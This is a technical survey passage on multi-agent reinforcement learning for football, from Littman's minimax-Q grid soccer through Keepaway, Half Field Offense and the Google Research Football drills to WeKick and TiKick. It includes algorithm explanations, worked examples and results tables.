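The payoffs in these matrix games are fixed, but in football the other team helps to set them. A through ball is worth a lot against a high defensive line and very little once the defenders drop back. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a method for two individual players with opposite rewards that solves a small matrix game in every state and is guaranteed to converge. A team whose players choose separately does not count as a single player, and researchers have built matrix games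 between two teams to study that case.

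## Grid soccer, Keepaway and Half Field Offense

Cooperative matrix games have no opponent and last one move, so researchers also built small versions of football. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reduced the game to one player a side on a grid. A decade later, Peter Stone and colleagues used parts of the eleven-a-side game from a robot-football simulator, with five to nine players on the pitch. Each version ran into problems when enlarged, for different reasons.

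### Littman's grid soccer

The board has four rows and five columns, with a goal at each end. On every turn, both players simultaneously choose to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still. The game then carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the player already standing there, so a good way to defend is to stand where the attacker wants to go. Carrying the ball into the goal earns one point. The game has only 760 positions, because one player can be on any of 20 squares, the other on any of the remaining 19, and either can have the ball.

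Ordinary Q-learning looks for one best action in each position, but in grid soccer a single action is not always enough. Littman shows a position in which a defender can block any fixed choice indefinitely, so the attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving south.

Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, therefore keeps a value for every combination of the agent's action a and the opponent's action o. Its update is:

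Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [ r + γ V(s′) ]

Q-learning takes V(s′) to be the highest action value in the next position. Minimax-Q uses the value that the agent can guarantee there against the worst possible opponent:

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

Here π(a) is the probability of choosing action a. Suppose an attacker can go straight ahead or round the side, and the defender can cover either path. Going straight ahead is worth 0.9 if the defender covers the side, going round is worth 0.6 if the defender covers the front, and running into the defender is worth 0. An attacker who always goes straight ahead gets 0 against a defender who knows this. An attacker who goes straight ahead 40% of the time gets 0.36 on average whatever the defender does, so V is 0.36. Minimax-Q finds these probabilities by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem,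 at every learning step.

Littman trained two minimax-Q learners and two Q-learners for a million steps each. One of each kind trained against a random player, and the other against a copy of the same kind of learner. He then froze the four policies and tested each against a random player, a hand-built player with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and a "challenger", a new Q-learner trained only to beat that policy. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

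| Policy | Against random | Against hand-built | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

All four policies did about equally well against the random player. Against the hand-built player, the Q-learner trained by self-play looked clearly best, but it then lost all of its roughly 1,200 completed games against its challenger. Littman found that this Q-learner had, by luck, learned a perfect defence against the hand-built player. He attributes the zero win rates to Q-learning producing fixed choices, because every fixed attack in this game has a perfect defence.

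The same pattern appeared 25 years later in Google Research Football, when Kurach and colleagues' second agent easily beat the first but could not beat the scripted bot. The simulator's built-in AI serves the same purpose as Littman's hand-built player, and a win rate against it is weak evidence of how a policy would fare against an opponent dedicated to beating it. Measuring exploitability exactly requires a best response, which is hard to compute, so *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests approximating one with ordinary reinforcement learning. A trained challenger like Littman's can show that a policy is weak, but its failure doesn't show that the policy is strong, because the challenger may have trained badly.

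Minimax-Q did worse than its theory predicts. In a symmetrical game, the ideal policy breaks even against any challenger, yet the better minimax-Q policy lost five of every eight completed games. Littman called it "beatable but only barely so", which seems generous, and blamed incomplete training. That is plausible, because minimax-Q has 19,000 values to learn here. A million steps update each about 53 times on average, and some positions come up less often than others. Littman and Csaba Szepesvári later proved that the algorithm converges, as Littman recounts in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*. The guarantee applies only if the learner keeps trying every combination of actions in every position.

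*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that minimax-Q keeps to its equilibrium strategy even when the opponent has weaknesses to exploit. This is one reason why breaking even with the hand-built player was a respectable result. Littman's retrospective also reports the objection that freezing the policies before the test stops an agent from correcting a habit once an opponent starts to exploit it. His original paper had already raised a counterargument, that an opponent could deliberately teach an agent that keeps learning a bad habit and then exploit it.

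Larger boards were manageable. In *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Lagoudakis and Parr (2002) replaced the table of values with a weighted sum of features. They learned good policies from a fairly small number of random games, and policies learned on small grids also worked on larger ones.

Adding players was much harder. In *Learning in Zero-Sum Team Markov Games Using Factored Value Functions*, Lagoudakis and Parr consider five players against four, with five actions each. The larger team has 5⁵ = 3,125 joint actions. The linear program needs a variable for the probability of each one and another for the value of the position, so it has 3,126 variables and 3,751 constraints. For ten footballers with 19 actions each, it would need about 6.1 trillion variables at every learning step.

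Their remedy is to write the team's value as a sum of terms that each involve only a few players, much as VDN later did with one player per term. In their example, the program shrinks to 121 variables and 215 constraints and still gives the same answer. However, players who share a term have to communicate when they choose, and the paper reports only this count, with no learning results. Researchers still use the one-against-one game, and *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games* (2024) runs its experiments on Littman's four-by-five board. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (Gautam, Mandal and Bhatnagar, 2025) replaces the table with a neural network, but the network still has one output for every pair of actions.

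### Keepaway

In *Keepaway Soccer*, Stone and Sutton judged that the machine learning of the time could not learn the whole eleven-a-side game, from sensors to movements, so they proposed a fragment of it. Keepaway runs on the simulator of RoboCup, an international robot-football competition. One team, the keepers, tries to hold on to the ball inside a small square area while the other team, the takers, tries to win it. An episode ends when the takers get the ball or it leaves the area.

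Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann (2005), in *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway*, wrote most of the football skills by hand, including kicking, intercepting and finding space. A keeper without the ball follows a fixed rule. Only the keeper on the ball makes a learned choice, either to hold the ball or to pass to a particular teammate. That keeper has three choices in a team of three and five in a team of five. The number of joint actions does not multiply with the size of the team, because only one player chooses at a time.

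The reward is also much easier to learn from than a reward for scoring goals. Each keeper's reward is the number of time steps from its decision until it next has the ball or the episode ends, so every decision brings a reward that directly measures what the team is trying to do.

Each keeper learns separately with a method called Sarsa:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the keeper takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value. For example, a keeper might expect a pass to lead to 90 more steps of possession. If the ball comes back after 40 steps and the keeper expects 60 more from its next action, its estimate for the pass moves from 90 towards 40 + 60 = 100.

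Keepers almost never meet exactly the same situation twice, so they also need a way to generalise. With three keepers and two takers, each keeper describes the situation with 13 distances and angles. Tile coding divides the range of each measurement into intervals in 32 slightly different ways. An action's estimated value is the sum of its weights for the 416 intervals that contain the current measurements. Similar situations share many intervals, so learning about one also changes the estimates for the others.

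In the first experiments with three keepers against two opponents, players had complete, noise-free vision. On a 20-by-20-metre square, keepers kept the ball for an average of 4.8 seconds when they always held it and 5.5 seconds when they chose actions at random. Learning raised this to around 15 seconds. With the simulator's usual noisy, 90-degree vision, the learned keepers kept the ball for 9.6 to 11.1 seconds, against 6.1 for random choice. A hand-written policy reached 9.6 seconds after a student tried about 30 settings for it, so learning did about as well as careful manual tuning.

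The learned keepers kept the ball longer than the hand-written policy on a 10-metre square (3.7 seconds against 2.7), but not on a 30-metre square (18.2 seconds against 19.8). Stone and colleagues suggest, based on how the keepers played, that large areas have an intuitive solution that a person can easily write down, but they did not test this.

The learned keepers also beat the benchmark policies at four against three and five against four. Stone and colleagues estimated by eye from the learning curves that training took about 15 hours of simulated time at three against two, 30 hours at four against three and 70 hours at five against four. Training time roughly doubled with each increase in team size, although the number of measurements grew only from 13 to 19 to 25. Seventy hours is about 2.5 million simulator steps, a fortieth of what Song and colleagues used for one eleven-a-side run.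 Each increase in team size added a keeper, a taker and another possible pass, so the experiments do not show which addition slowed learning.

One experiment varied the number of learners while keeping the number of players fixed. Stone and colleagues first trained three keepers together, then made one, two or all three start again from scratch while any others kept their trained policies. A single learner improved much faster than two or three learning at once, and two were no faster than three. All three arrangements eventually reached roughly the same level of play.

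The choice of algorithm also mainly affected learning speed. Q-learning took 40 to 50 hours, compared with 15 to 20 for Sarsa. Q-learning's results varied more between runs, but its best policies were about as good as Sarsa's.

### Half Field Offense

Keepaway leaves out scoring. *Half Field Offense in RoboCup Soccer* (Kalyanakrishnan, Liu and Stone, 2007) adds it, with four attackers playing against four defenders and a goalkeeper on half of a full-size pitch. Because hand-written skills carry out each action and the other attackers keep to a fixed formation, the only decision is which of five actions the attacker on the ball takes: a pass to one of three teammates, a dribble or a shot. The experiments also give players all-round vision and drop the offside rule. *Half Field Offense* (Hausknecht, Mupparaju and colleagues, 2016) later released the task as a learning environment, partly because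 the full RoboCup game can take several weeks to set up.

The reward is 1 for a goal and 0 for an action that keeps the ball with the attacking team. An attack earns −0.1 if it ends with the goalkeeper catching the ball or the ball going out, and −0.2 if it ends with a defender on the ball. Attackers who choose actions at random score in fewer than 1% of episodes, so goals are rare at the start of training.

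The Keepaway method learned slowly in Half Field Offense. Its results there were still rising gradually after 50 hours, whereas in Keepaway they usually levelled off after 15. It reached a scoring rate of 23% in Half Field Offense after 30,000 episodes.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to when each player learns and which experience it learns from. Suppose attacker A passes to B, who dribbles, exchanges passes with C and shoots, while D never touches the ball. Under the Keepaway method, A updates its estimate for the pass only when it next has the ball or the episode ends. If the goalkeeper catches the shot, A's good pass earns −0.1 because of something B did much later. This delay does little harm in Keepaway, where the reward is the elapsed time. D learns nothing from the episode, and if the shot scores, only B learns that shooting from there can produce a goal.

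In the new method, every player broadcasts its situation, action and reward as soon as the action ends. All four attackers then update their estimates using the next player's situation and action, so A's pass is now judged by the value of B having the ball in that position. The attackers start with the same estimates and make almost the same updates, so in effect they share one policy, as players do under parameter sharing. The team scored in 32% of episodes and overtook a hand-written policy within 2,000 episodes.

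The gap between 23% and 32% is well supported, since each curve averages at least 30 runs and the advantage also appeared with neural networks and another way of approximating values. The evidence for the explanation is weaker because the new method both updates sooner and lets each player learn from four players' experience. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues also tested teams in which only some players shared experience, and more sharing generally led to faster learning. But those tests changed the timing and the amount of experience together, so they don't show how much each contributed. When the researchers informally tried sharing in Keepaway, learning was faster but the final play was not significantly better.

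It is also unclear which change to the task caused the difficulty. *R2D-RL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a full-match learning environment on the same simulator, points to sparser rewards, larger sets of states and actions, and more complex coordination. The growth in joint actions that makes minimax-Q impractical for teams cannot be the cause here, since only the player on the ball makes a learned choice. Rare goals and delayed credit fit the results better, though no experiment changes the reward while keeping the players and the pitch the same.

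Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues also trained their attackers against defenders from UvA Trilearn, the team that won the 2003 RoboCup simulation league. These defenders position themselves to block passes. After 30,000 episodes, the scoring rate was 11% with sharing and 5% without, and UvA's own attackers did about as well as the sharing team. The 32% therefore depends heavily on the defence the attackers faced. Neither this study nor the Keepaway one trained opponents specifically to stop the learned team, as Littman's challenger test did.

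## Short attacking drills in the Football Academy

Google Research Football includes eleven practice drills, which Kurach and colleagues call the Football Academy. They range from running the ball into an empty goal to playing against eleven opponents who stand still. Each agent picks one of the simulator's basic actions ten times a second, whereas in Half Field Offense hand-written skills moved the players.

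The most popular drill is three against one with keeper. Three attackers start at the edge of the penalty area, one on each side and one in the centre. The central attacker has the ball and faces the only defender, with the goalkeeper behind the defender. In the two counter-attack drills, four attackers run at a keeper and either one defender (the easy version) or two (the hard version), while everyone else runs back towards the ball. A drill ends when the team scores or loses the ball, when play stops, or after 400 steps. A "win" means one goal from one attack, so a 90% win rate in a drill can't be compared with winning 90% of matches.

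### What each feature of a drill removes

Starting near goal makes the first reward much easier to find. In three against one, one pass and a shot can be enough to score, so a team acting at random will occasionally do it. In a match, the same team first has to win the ball and bring it up the pitch. The usual exploration schedule widens this gap. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) cuts the share of random actions from 100% to 5% over the first 100,000 steps. That period contains at least 250 attacks in a drill, but it would contain only 33 full matches, probably with hardly any goals to learn from.

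**Few players** mean fewer joint actions and a much smaller input. The state has 26 numbers in three against one, 30 in the easy counter-attack and 34 in the hard one. These sizes fit a count of four numbers for each included player (position and direction of movement) and six for the ball. Three attackers, a defender and a keeper give 5 × 4 + 6 = 26, while all 22 players in a match would give 94. In the counter-attacks, the state leaves out the players who are running back, so its designers have already chosen the relevant players for the agents.

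Short episodes make credit assignment easier. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Jo and colleagues use, a goal 30 steps ahead keeps 74% of its value, while a goal 500 steps ahead keeps 0.7%. Because losing the ball ends the drill, the agents also never have to recover their positions or choose between attacking and protecting a lead.

A fixed scripted defence starts every attack from the same positions and follows the same rules, so a team can do well by finding one weakness and using it every time.

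### What new algorithms gained on the drills

*Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced CDS, the method that Fu and colleagues compared with PPO. Parameter sharing can make agents behave alike, and if all three attackers run to the ball, nobody is free to receive a pass. To counter this, CDS gives each agent a small network of its own alongside the shared one, and adds a bonus for behaviour that reveals which agent produced it. Later papers have often used CDS as a baseline on the drills.

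**Remembering good attacks.** One of these papers is *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, whose method is called EMTC. It deals with the slow spread of value backwards from a goal. After each attack, a memory stores every position the team passed through, together with the highest return that the team has ever obtained from there. When the team later reaches a similar position, it receives a bonus:

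bonus = γ × (successful visits / all visits) × (remembered return − current estimate)

Suppose the team has reached a position 50 times and scored from 10 of those attacks. If the remembered return is 0.9 and the current estimate 0.1, the bonus is 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.16. Every position in a successful attack gains value at once, instead of one step at a time.

The memory can match a position to the wrong entry, or overrate a position after a lucky goal. EMTC therefore checks whether the remembered returns of consecutive positions agree. It computes Δ = |r + γH(s′) − H(s)|, where H is the remembered return, and multiplies the bonus by exp(−Δ²/2τ²). If H is 0.9 for one position and 0.2 for the next, with no reward in between, Δ is about 0.70. This cuts the bonus by 16% at the start of training, when τ is 1.2, and by half at the end, when τ is 0.6.

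The experiments used the three drills above and paid only +1 for a goal and −1 for conceding. Each win rate comes from five training runs with 16 test attacks each. EMU is an earlier method that gives the same kind of bonus without the check. The table shows win rates in percent:

| Method | Three against one | Counter-attack, easy | Counter-attack, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 30.2 | 17.0 | 25.6 |
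| QPLEX | 10.9 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CDS | 30.3 | 5.1 | 12.7 |
| EMU with QPLEX | 50.2 | 25.0 | 37.9 |
| EMU with CDS | 65.1 | 50.4 | 34.8 |
| EMTC with QPLEX | 91.3 | 64.1 | 62.6 |
| EMTC with CDS | 94.5 | 72.1 | 48.0 |

EMTC beat EMU by 28 percentage points on average and by at least 13 in every case. The check on the memory seems to matter. When the researchers fixed τ at 1.5, which lets most bonuses through, the agents improved quickly but finished with a very low win rate, presumably because they were collecting bonuses instead of scoring.

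The baselines are harder to interpret because their results vary widely between studies. CDS won 30.3% of attacks in three against one here, but between 73.7% and 83.6% in Fu and colleagues' experiments. QMIX won 30.2% here and 86.9% in Song and colleagues' comparison. These differences are larger than the average improvement from EMU to EMTC. Rewards and training time probably explain part of them, since Fu and colleagues' drills included the checkpoint reward and Song and colleagues trained for ten million steps. A new method's lead over its baselines therefore applies to one training setup, and a weak baseline may only need a denser reward or more steps to improve. The drills' names are also unreliable guides to difficulty, because QMIX, CDS and EMU with QPLEX all did better in the "hard" counter-attack than in the "easy" one.

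Jo and colleagues start with a type of matrix game that QMIX fails at. Two agents earn 8 if both choose A, 7 if both choose B and 6 if both choose C. After training has settled, they swap the payoffs for A and C, making C the best choice. QMIX fails before and after the swap. Weighted QMIX finds the best outcome at first but stays with A after the swap, because it has kept no record of the alternatives.

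S2Q trains three value functions instead of one. The first learns the best joint action. The second learns from the same targets, but with the value of that action pushed down, so it learns the second-best joint action. The third does the same with both earlier actions pushed down. During training, the team chooses among the three actions with probabilities that depend on their estimated values, so it usually plays the best one. With payoffs of 8, 7 and 6 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

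The agents must all switch to the same option at the same moment, so they exchange messages during training to agree on it. After training they use only the first value function and need no messages. Across six StarCraft battles, S2Q won 73.4% on average, but only 46.2% when each agent picked an option separately, close to QMIX's 43.9%. As in the climbing game, trying a promising alternative helps little if one teammate tries it alone.

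Jo and colleagues used two drills, one with three against one and a larger one with four attackers against two defenders and a keeper, again rewarding only goals. In both, S2Q learned faster than eight other methods and performed better by the end of training. The larger drill also contains the kind of shift that the matrix game imitates. The agents first learn to take long shots, which rarely score but earn a reward when they do. Later they find that moving closer or passing works better. A learner that had stopped trying passes by then would be stuck with long shots.

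**Sending messages.** *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write a short program that decides what each agent tells its teammates. The model then revises the program twice, using data on which parts of the state the agents still cannot work out. The two football tests were "three against one" and "run, pass and shoot". In the second, an unmarked wide player has the ball and a defender marks the only teammate. Agents were again rewarded only for goals.

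LMAC beat every other communication method on these drills. It also beat a version of QMIX whose agents receive the full state, which suggests that the messages' content was not the main reason. In these drills an agent's observation contains as many numbers as the state (26 and 22), so agents have little to tell each other. Bae and colleagues suggest that the full state makes the input too large and that LMAC learns a more compact summary of it. That is possible, but 26 numbers are not many for a neural network. Jo and colleagues gave their baselines a similar learned summary in the drill with four attackers, and it made almost no difference.

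### Changing the defence

A method that does well against one scripted defence may have learned only that defence's weaknesses. *SLICR* tests this with a single learning attacker who starts at midfield and has to beat the goalkeeper. In the first drill, five opponents chase from behind, and in the second, two of the five stand between the attacker and the goal. The opposing teams include the built-in AI and others the researchers trained with PPO methods to play in different ways.

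The method takes its objective from strategy logic, a formal language that can distinguish two goals that sound similar. One is to find a single way of playing that works against every opponent. The other is to find, for every opponent, some way of playing that works. For the second goal, the attacker's network includes a part that estimates from recent play which kind of opponent it is facing. The table gives goals per 100 attacks, against opponents from training and against new ones:

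| Attacker | Chasers only, known | Chasers only, new | Two defenders ahead, known | Two defenders ahead, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strategy for all opponents | 12 | 14 | 24 | 12 |
| Adapts to the opponent | 47 | 37 | 40 | 44 |

The adaptive attacker scored between 1.7 and 3.9 times as often as the single-strategy attacker. Its network has almost twice as many parameters (630,000 against 334,000), so adaptation may not explain the whole gain. Still, the single-strategy attacker scored at most 24 times in 100 attacks, even against opponents it had trained with. Unlike a drill with one fixed defence, a match against a learning opponent requires an attacker to tell opponents apart.

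SLICR's lead over LIAM, another method that models opponents, was as much as 30 to 35 goals per 100 attacks in the first two drills. It shrank to at most 10 when there were four defenders between the attacker and the goal. None of these drills has a second attacker, so they don't test whether a whole team could adapt together.

### The parallel from StarCraft

Researchers have found the same problem in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which includes the StarCraft battles that Fu and colleagues used. Each agent sees only what is near its unit, and a script controls the opponent. Agents earn rewards for damaging and killing enemy units and for winning, so they receive feedback within seconds of first contact.

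By 2026 the best methods had almost saturated the benchmark. EMTC with CDS won 100% of battles on three of the six maps tested, 99.2% and 98.4% on two more, and 89.4% on the last. The states of these battles contain between 68 and 322 numbers, many more than those of the football drills, so the battles aren't easier because their states are smaller. Their denser reward is a more likely reason.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *SMACv2*, tested how much agents need to observe by training policies whose only input was the number of the current time step. Such a policy can only learn a fixed sequence of orders, such as walking left for ten steps and then attacking. These policies still won a substantial share of battles on many maps. In SMAC, each battle starts with the same units in the same places, and the scripted opponent responds in much the same way, so a memorised plan often works.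 A high win rate on such a map does not show that agents have learned to coordinate in response to what they see.

Ellis and colleagues then built SMACv2, a benchmark that randomises the starting positions and unit types for each battle, so a memorised sequence of orders no longer works. In the five-against-five battles, each unit has a 45% chance of being one common type, a 45% chance of being another, and a 10% chance of being a rarer type.

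Bae and colleagues ran QMIX on three versions of this benchmark, named after StarCraft's three armies. After three million steps, QMIX won 61.7%, 48.4% and 34.8% of battles. It won 64.8%, 56.4% and 40.1% when it also received the complete state as input, and LMAC won 67.9%, 58.0% and 42.2%. Even agents that see everything fall far short of 100%, so hidden information explains only a small part of the difficulty. The rest probably comes from having to find a good plan for each new situation.

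The football drills resemble the original SMAC in that the players start in the same places every time and the same script controls the defence. The simulator's randomness makes exact repetition impossible, but a fixed plan such as "pass left, run forward, shoot" could still score often. A policy that sees only the clock would be a useful control in three against one. If it scored in half of its attacks, another method's 60% win rate would be much less impressive than it seems.

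The same weakness appears in StarCraft when the opponent varies. *SLICR* also covers a three-against-three battle in which the opposing team can follow one of several learned strategies. LIAM won about 40% of battles against opponents from training and almost none against new ones. SLICR won all of its battles against the training opponents and about 90% against the new ones, so learning to handle new opponents is possible at this scale.

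### Rewards from a vision-language model

Most papers that introduce a method on the drills do not go on to test it in full matches. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), however, reports tests on both counter-attacks and eleven-a-side matches. Its method changes the reward but not the learning algorithm.

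The method uses a vision-language model, which can measure how well a picture matches a sentence. The picture shows the current state of play, and the sentence describes what good play looks like. The score, written Φ(s), acts as a potential, and the agents receive an extra reward at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If an attack raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, with γ at 0.99, the extra reward is about 0.30. If the team then retreats to the earlier position, it loses about 0.30, so it cannot collect rewards by going back and forth. Over an episode, the sum of the extra rewards depends only on the first and last positions, so shaping of this form does not change which policy is best. A second, larger model reviews replays and training records and chooses which description to use next, because good play in defence differs from good play in attack.

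Ma and colleagues report that their method had higher win rates than the methods they compared it with. The form of the reward suggests why one method could help in both settings. A potential-based reward applies to every attack, whereas the checkpoint reward runs out early in a match. It can also reward a good defensive shape if the description mentions it. However, the guarantee about the best policy doesn't mean that the agents will find it, and a description that suits the scripted opponent may guide them poorly against a stronger one.

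### Why researchers still use drills

Drills take less computation than full matches. Ten million steps contain at least 25,000 attacks in a drill, but only about 3,300 full matches. Training the networks takes much longer than running the simulator. Jo and colleagues needed a little over two hours per million steps for a StarCraft battle with ten agents, on one graphics card that a university group can afford. To compare nine methods on eight tasks with five runs each, they had to train about 360 times. Almost no group could make a similar comparison with runs on the scale of TiZero's, which took 45 days.

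Repeated runs are especially valuable because results vary widely. QMIX's win rate in EMTC's version of three against one had a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points across runs. With one run per method, a lucky start could be mistaken for a better algorithm. Runs that take little compute also let researchers remove one component at a time, as Jo and colleagues did when they had agents choose their options separately.

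A drill can also isolate a skill that a match would hide. A team may fail to score in a match because it cannot win the ball, loses its shape or never reaches the penalty area, and the score does not show which of these went wrong. In four against two, the attackers already have the ball near goal, so researchers can see whether and when they start to pass instead of shooting. Failure on a drill is also informative. In EMTC's tests, QPLEX scored in about one in ten attacks from the edge of the penalty area, and a longer game with the same rewards would make its task harder.

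## Full matches with one controlled player, from the first benchmark to TiKick

A drill differs from a match in so many ways that failure in the match doesn't reveal its cause. Researchers can narrow down the causes by keeping the full match, with eleven opponents and 3,000 steps, but letting the learner control only one player at a time. In this mode, the simulator's default, the learner controls the player on the ball in attack and, as *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes, the player closest to the ball in defence. A script moves the teammates, so the learner has no joint actions to search and no other learners to coordinate with.

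### The first baselines

Kurach and colleagues tested three algorithms in this setting against the scripted opponent. They ran PPO on a single machine with 16 parallel workers. IMPALA, a policy-gradient method for large clusters, used 500 copies of the game that sent their experience to one central learner. The learner corrects for the slightly outdated policy each copy was using. Ape-X DQN, a distributed form of Q-learning, used 150 copies.

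PPO trained for up to 50 million steps (about 17,000 matches), and the other two for up to 500 million (about 167,000 matches). The table gives the average goal difference per match over five training runs on version 1 of the simulator. "Goals" means that the learner received only the scoring reward, and "+ CP" means that it also received the checkpoint reward.

| Algorithm and steps | Easy, goals | Easy, + CP | Medium, goals | Medium, + CP | Hard, goals | Hard, + CP |
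|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 20 million | 1.34 | 3.26 | −0.71 | −0.29 | −1.11 | −0.81 |
| PPO, 50 million | 2.75 | 5.53 | −0.49 | −0.25 | −1.08 | −0.81 |
| IMPALA, 20 million | −0.35 | −0.52 | −0.79 | −0.94 | −1.16 | −1.34 |
| IMPALA, 500 million | 7.79 | 12.40 | 0.61 | 4.49 | −0.39 | 1.66 |
| Ape-X DQN, 20 million | −0.56 | −0.49 | −1.14 | −1.35 | −1.39 | −1.63 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million | 6.52 | 6.52 | −0.64 | −0.09 | −1.07 | −0.47 |

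Only IMPALA with 500 million steps and the checkpoint reward beat the hard opponent. With 20 million steps, PPO beat the easy opponent and IMPALA lost to it. So IMPALA's advantage came from playing many more matches, not from learning more from each one. Kurach and colleagues did not run PPO for 500 million steps, so the table doesn't show which algorithm is better with that much training.

The checkpoint reward improved IMPALA's final goal difference by 4.6 goals against the easy opponent, 3.9 against the medium one and 2.1 against the hard one. This is surprising because a team collects the whole reward in its first few good attacks of a match. A likely reason is that the network's input, a stack of pitch maps, does not record which checkpoints the team has already collected, so a policy that learns to carry the ball forward for the reward keeps doing so in later attacks. Kurach and colleagues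 concluded that Ape-X DQN did not benefit from the checkpoint reward, although its goal difference rose by more than half a goal against both the medium and the hard opponent.

The results against the hard opponent may understate what the algorithms could do, because the researchers tuned the settings only against the easy opponent. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each algorithm and reward, with three runs each. For IMPALA and Ape-X DQN, each search took about 150 billion steps, which few groups could repeat.

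Google later got a better result against the hard opponent with SEED, a system that runs the policy network on central accelerators instead of on each machine that simulates matches. *SEED RL* (2019) reports that this cut the cost of running experiments by 40% to 80%. *Massively Scaling Reinforcement Learning with SEED RL* attributes the improvement in football to a larger network, a higher input resolution and more training, none of which addresses coordination between players.

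Kurach and colleagues also tried controlling several players at once, but only in the three-against-one drill. They trained IMPALA to control one, two or all three attackers, and the script moved the others. The best possible score in this drill is 1.

| Players controlled | After 5 million steps | After 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

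Learners with scripted teammates did much better early in training, but the teams with more learned players ended up better. A researcher who stopped after five million steps would have concluded that controlling all three players doesn't work. The same mistake is also a risk in full matches, where training for long enough takes far more compute.

### The Kaggle contest and WeKick

In 2020, Google and Manchester City F.C. ran a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, in which more than 1,000 teams submitted programs to play full matches against each other. Each program controlled one player at a time (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *TiZero*).

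Entries in the contest played against other teams' programs, so a policy that had only learned to beat the built-in AI would have been at a disadvantage. WeKick, from Tencent AI Lab, won with a system adapted from one that Tencent had built for a five-a-side battle game. Tencent Tech's *How Tencent’s WeKick AI Dominated the Google Football Kaggle Competition* gives WeKick's final score as 1785.8, but wrongly suggests that a separate agent controlled each player.

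WeKick's developers trained it with self-play and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a second network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent earns a reward for behaviour that this network classifies as the expert's. The experts were other teams, according to Programmer DD's *How Self‑Play and GAIL Powered the WeKick AI to Win the First*. The developers combined this reward with hand-designed ones, and also used the GAIL-trained model as a fixed opponent for further training.

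Self-play tended to produce a single style of play, so the developers set up a league of different policies to serve as opponents. They first trained a base model to dribble, pass and shoot, then trained several models, each with its own style, against the main model. Finally, they trained a master model against its own past versions and all the style models. In Tencent's internal ratings, the master model finished more than 200 points above the base model and 80 above the best style model.

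These gains came from varied opponents, which address the non-transitivity problem, and the training did not have to solve coordination between learned teammates. Neither account reports results without GAIL or without the league, so they don't show how much each contributed. Imitation was not essential for a high placing. The team liveinparis finished sixth of 1,141 with PPO and self-play from scratch, and seungeunrho (2020) published its code in *Google Research Football Competition*.

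Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) later reused that code's input features, such as each player's position relative to the closest teammate and opponent, in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, a separate paper from their comparison of seven methods. In their full matches with ten learned players, this input of 217 numbers worked much better than the simulator's standard 115.

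### TiKick: from one player's data to ten players

A team of ten learned players has to score its first goals before it can learn from them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *TiKick* by starting from recorded matches of an agent that could already play.

The researchers had WeKick play against itself for 21,947 matches and stored the observations, actions and rewards. The data covers about 66 million steps, but each step contains a decision by only one player on the recorded team.

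When a network trained to copy WeKick controlled all ten outfield players, they huddled together because each one tried to get the ball. WeKick almost always controls the player nearest the ball, so its data contain very few examples of what a distant full-back should do.

Huang and colleagues turned each step of WeKick's play into ten training examples, one per outfield player. Each player has a separate input of 268 numbers, which include relative positions and possible offsides. The players WeKick was not controlling are labelled with an added action, "built-in", which hands the player to the script. If WeKick was controlling the left winger and played a short pass, the winger's example is labelled as a short pass and the other nine are labelled "built-in". One shared network learns from all the examples.

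**Learning from the recordings.** The starting point is behaviour cloning, which trains the network to give a high probability to the recorded action. The loss for each example is −log π(u | o), where u is the action and o is what the player has observed so far. Because about nine labels in ten are "built-in", a network can be right 90% of the time by always choosing it, and the researchers found that their cloned network tended to do so. They made four changes:

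- They gave each type of action its own weight in the loss, so that the common "built-in" examples don't drown out the others. If "built-in" had a weight of one ninth, for example, the nine scripted players together would count as much as the one WeKick controlled.
- They added a penalty of −log(1 − p) for the player that WeKick controlled, where p is the probability that the network gives to "built-in". The penalty is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and only 0.1 when p is 0.1.
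- They discarded every recorded trajectory with a total reward below 3, so the network copied only play in which the team outscored its opponent by at least three goals.
- They trained a value network on the recorded rewards and used it to estimate each step's advantage A, the difference between the return that followed and the return the value network expected. Each step's weight is exp(A/β), within fixed limits, where β controls how strongly the advantage counts. With β at 1, a step that turned out half a goal better than expected counts 1.65 times as much as an average one, and a step that turned out half a goal worse counts 0.61 times as much.

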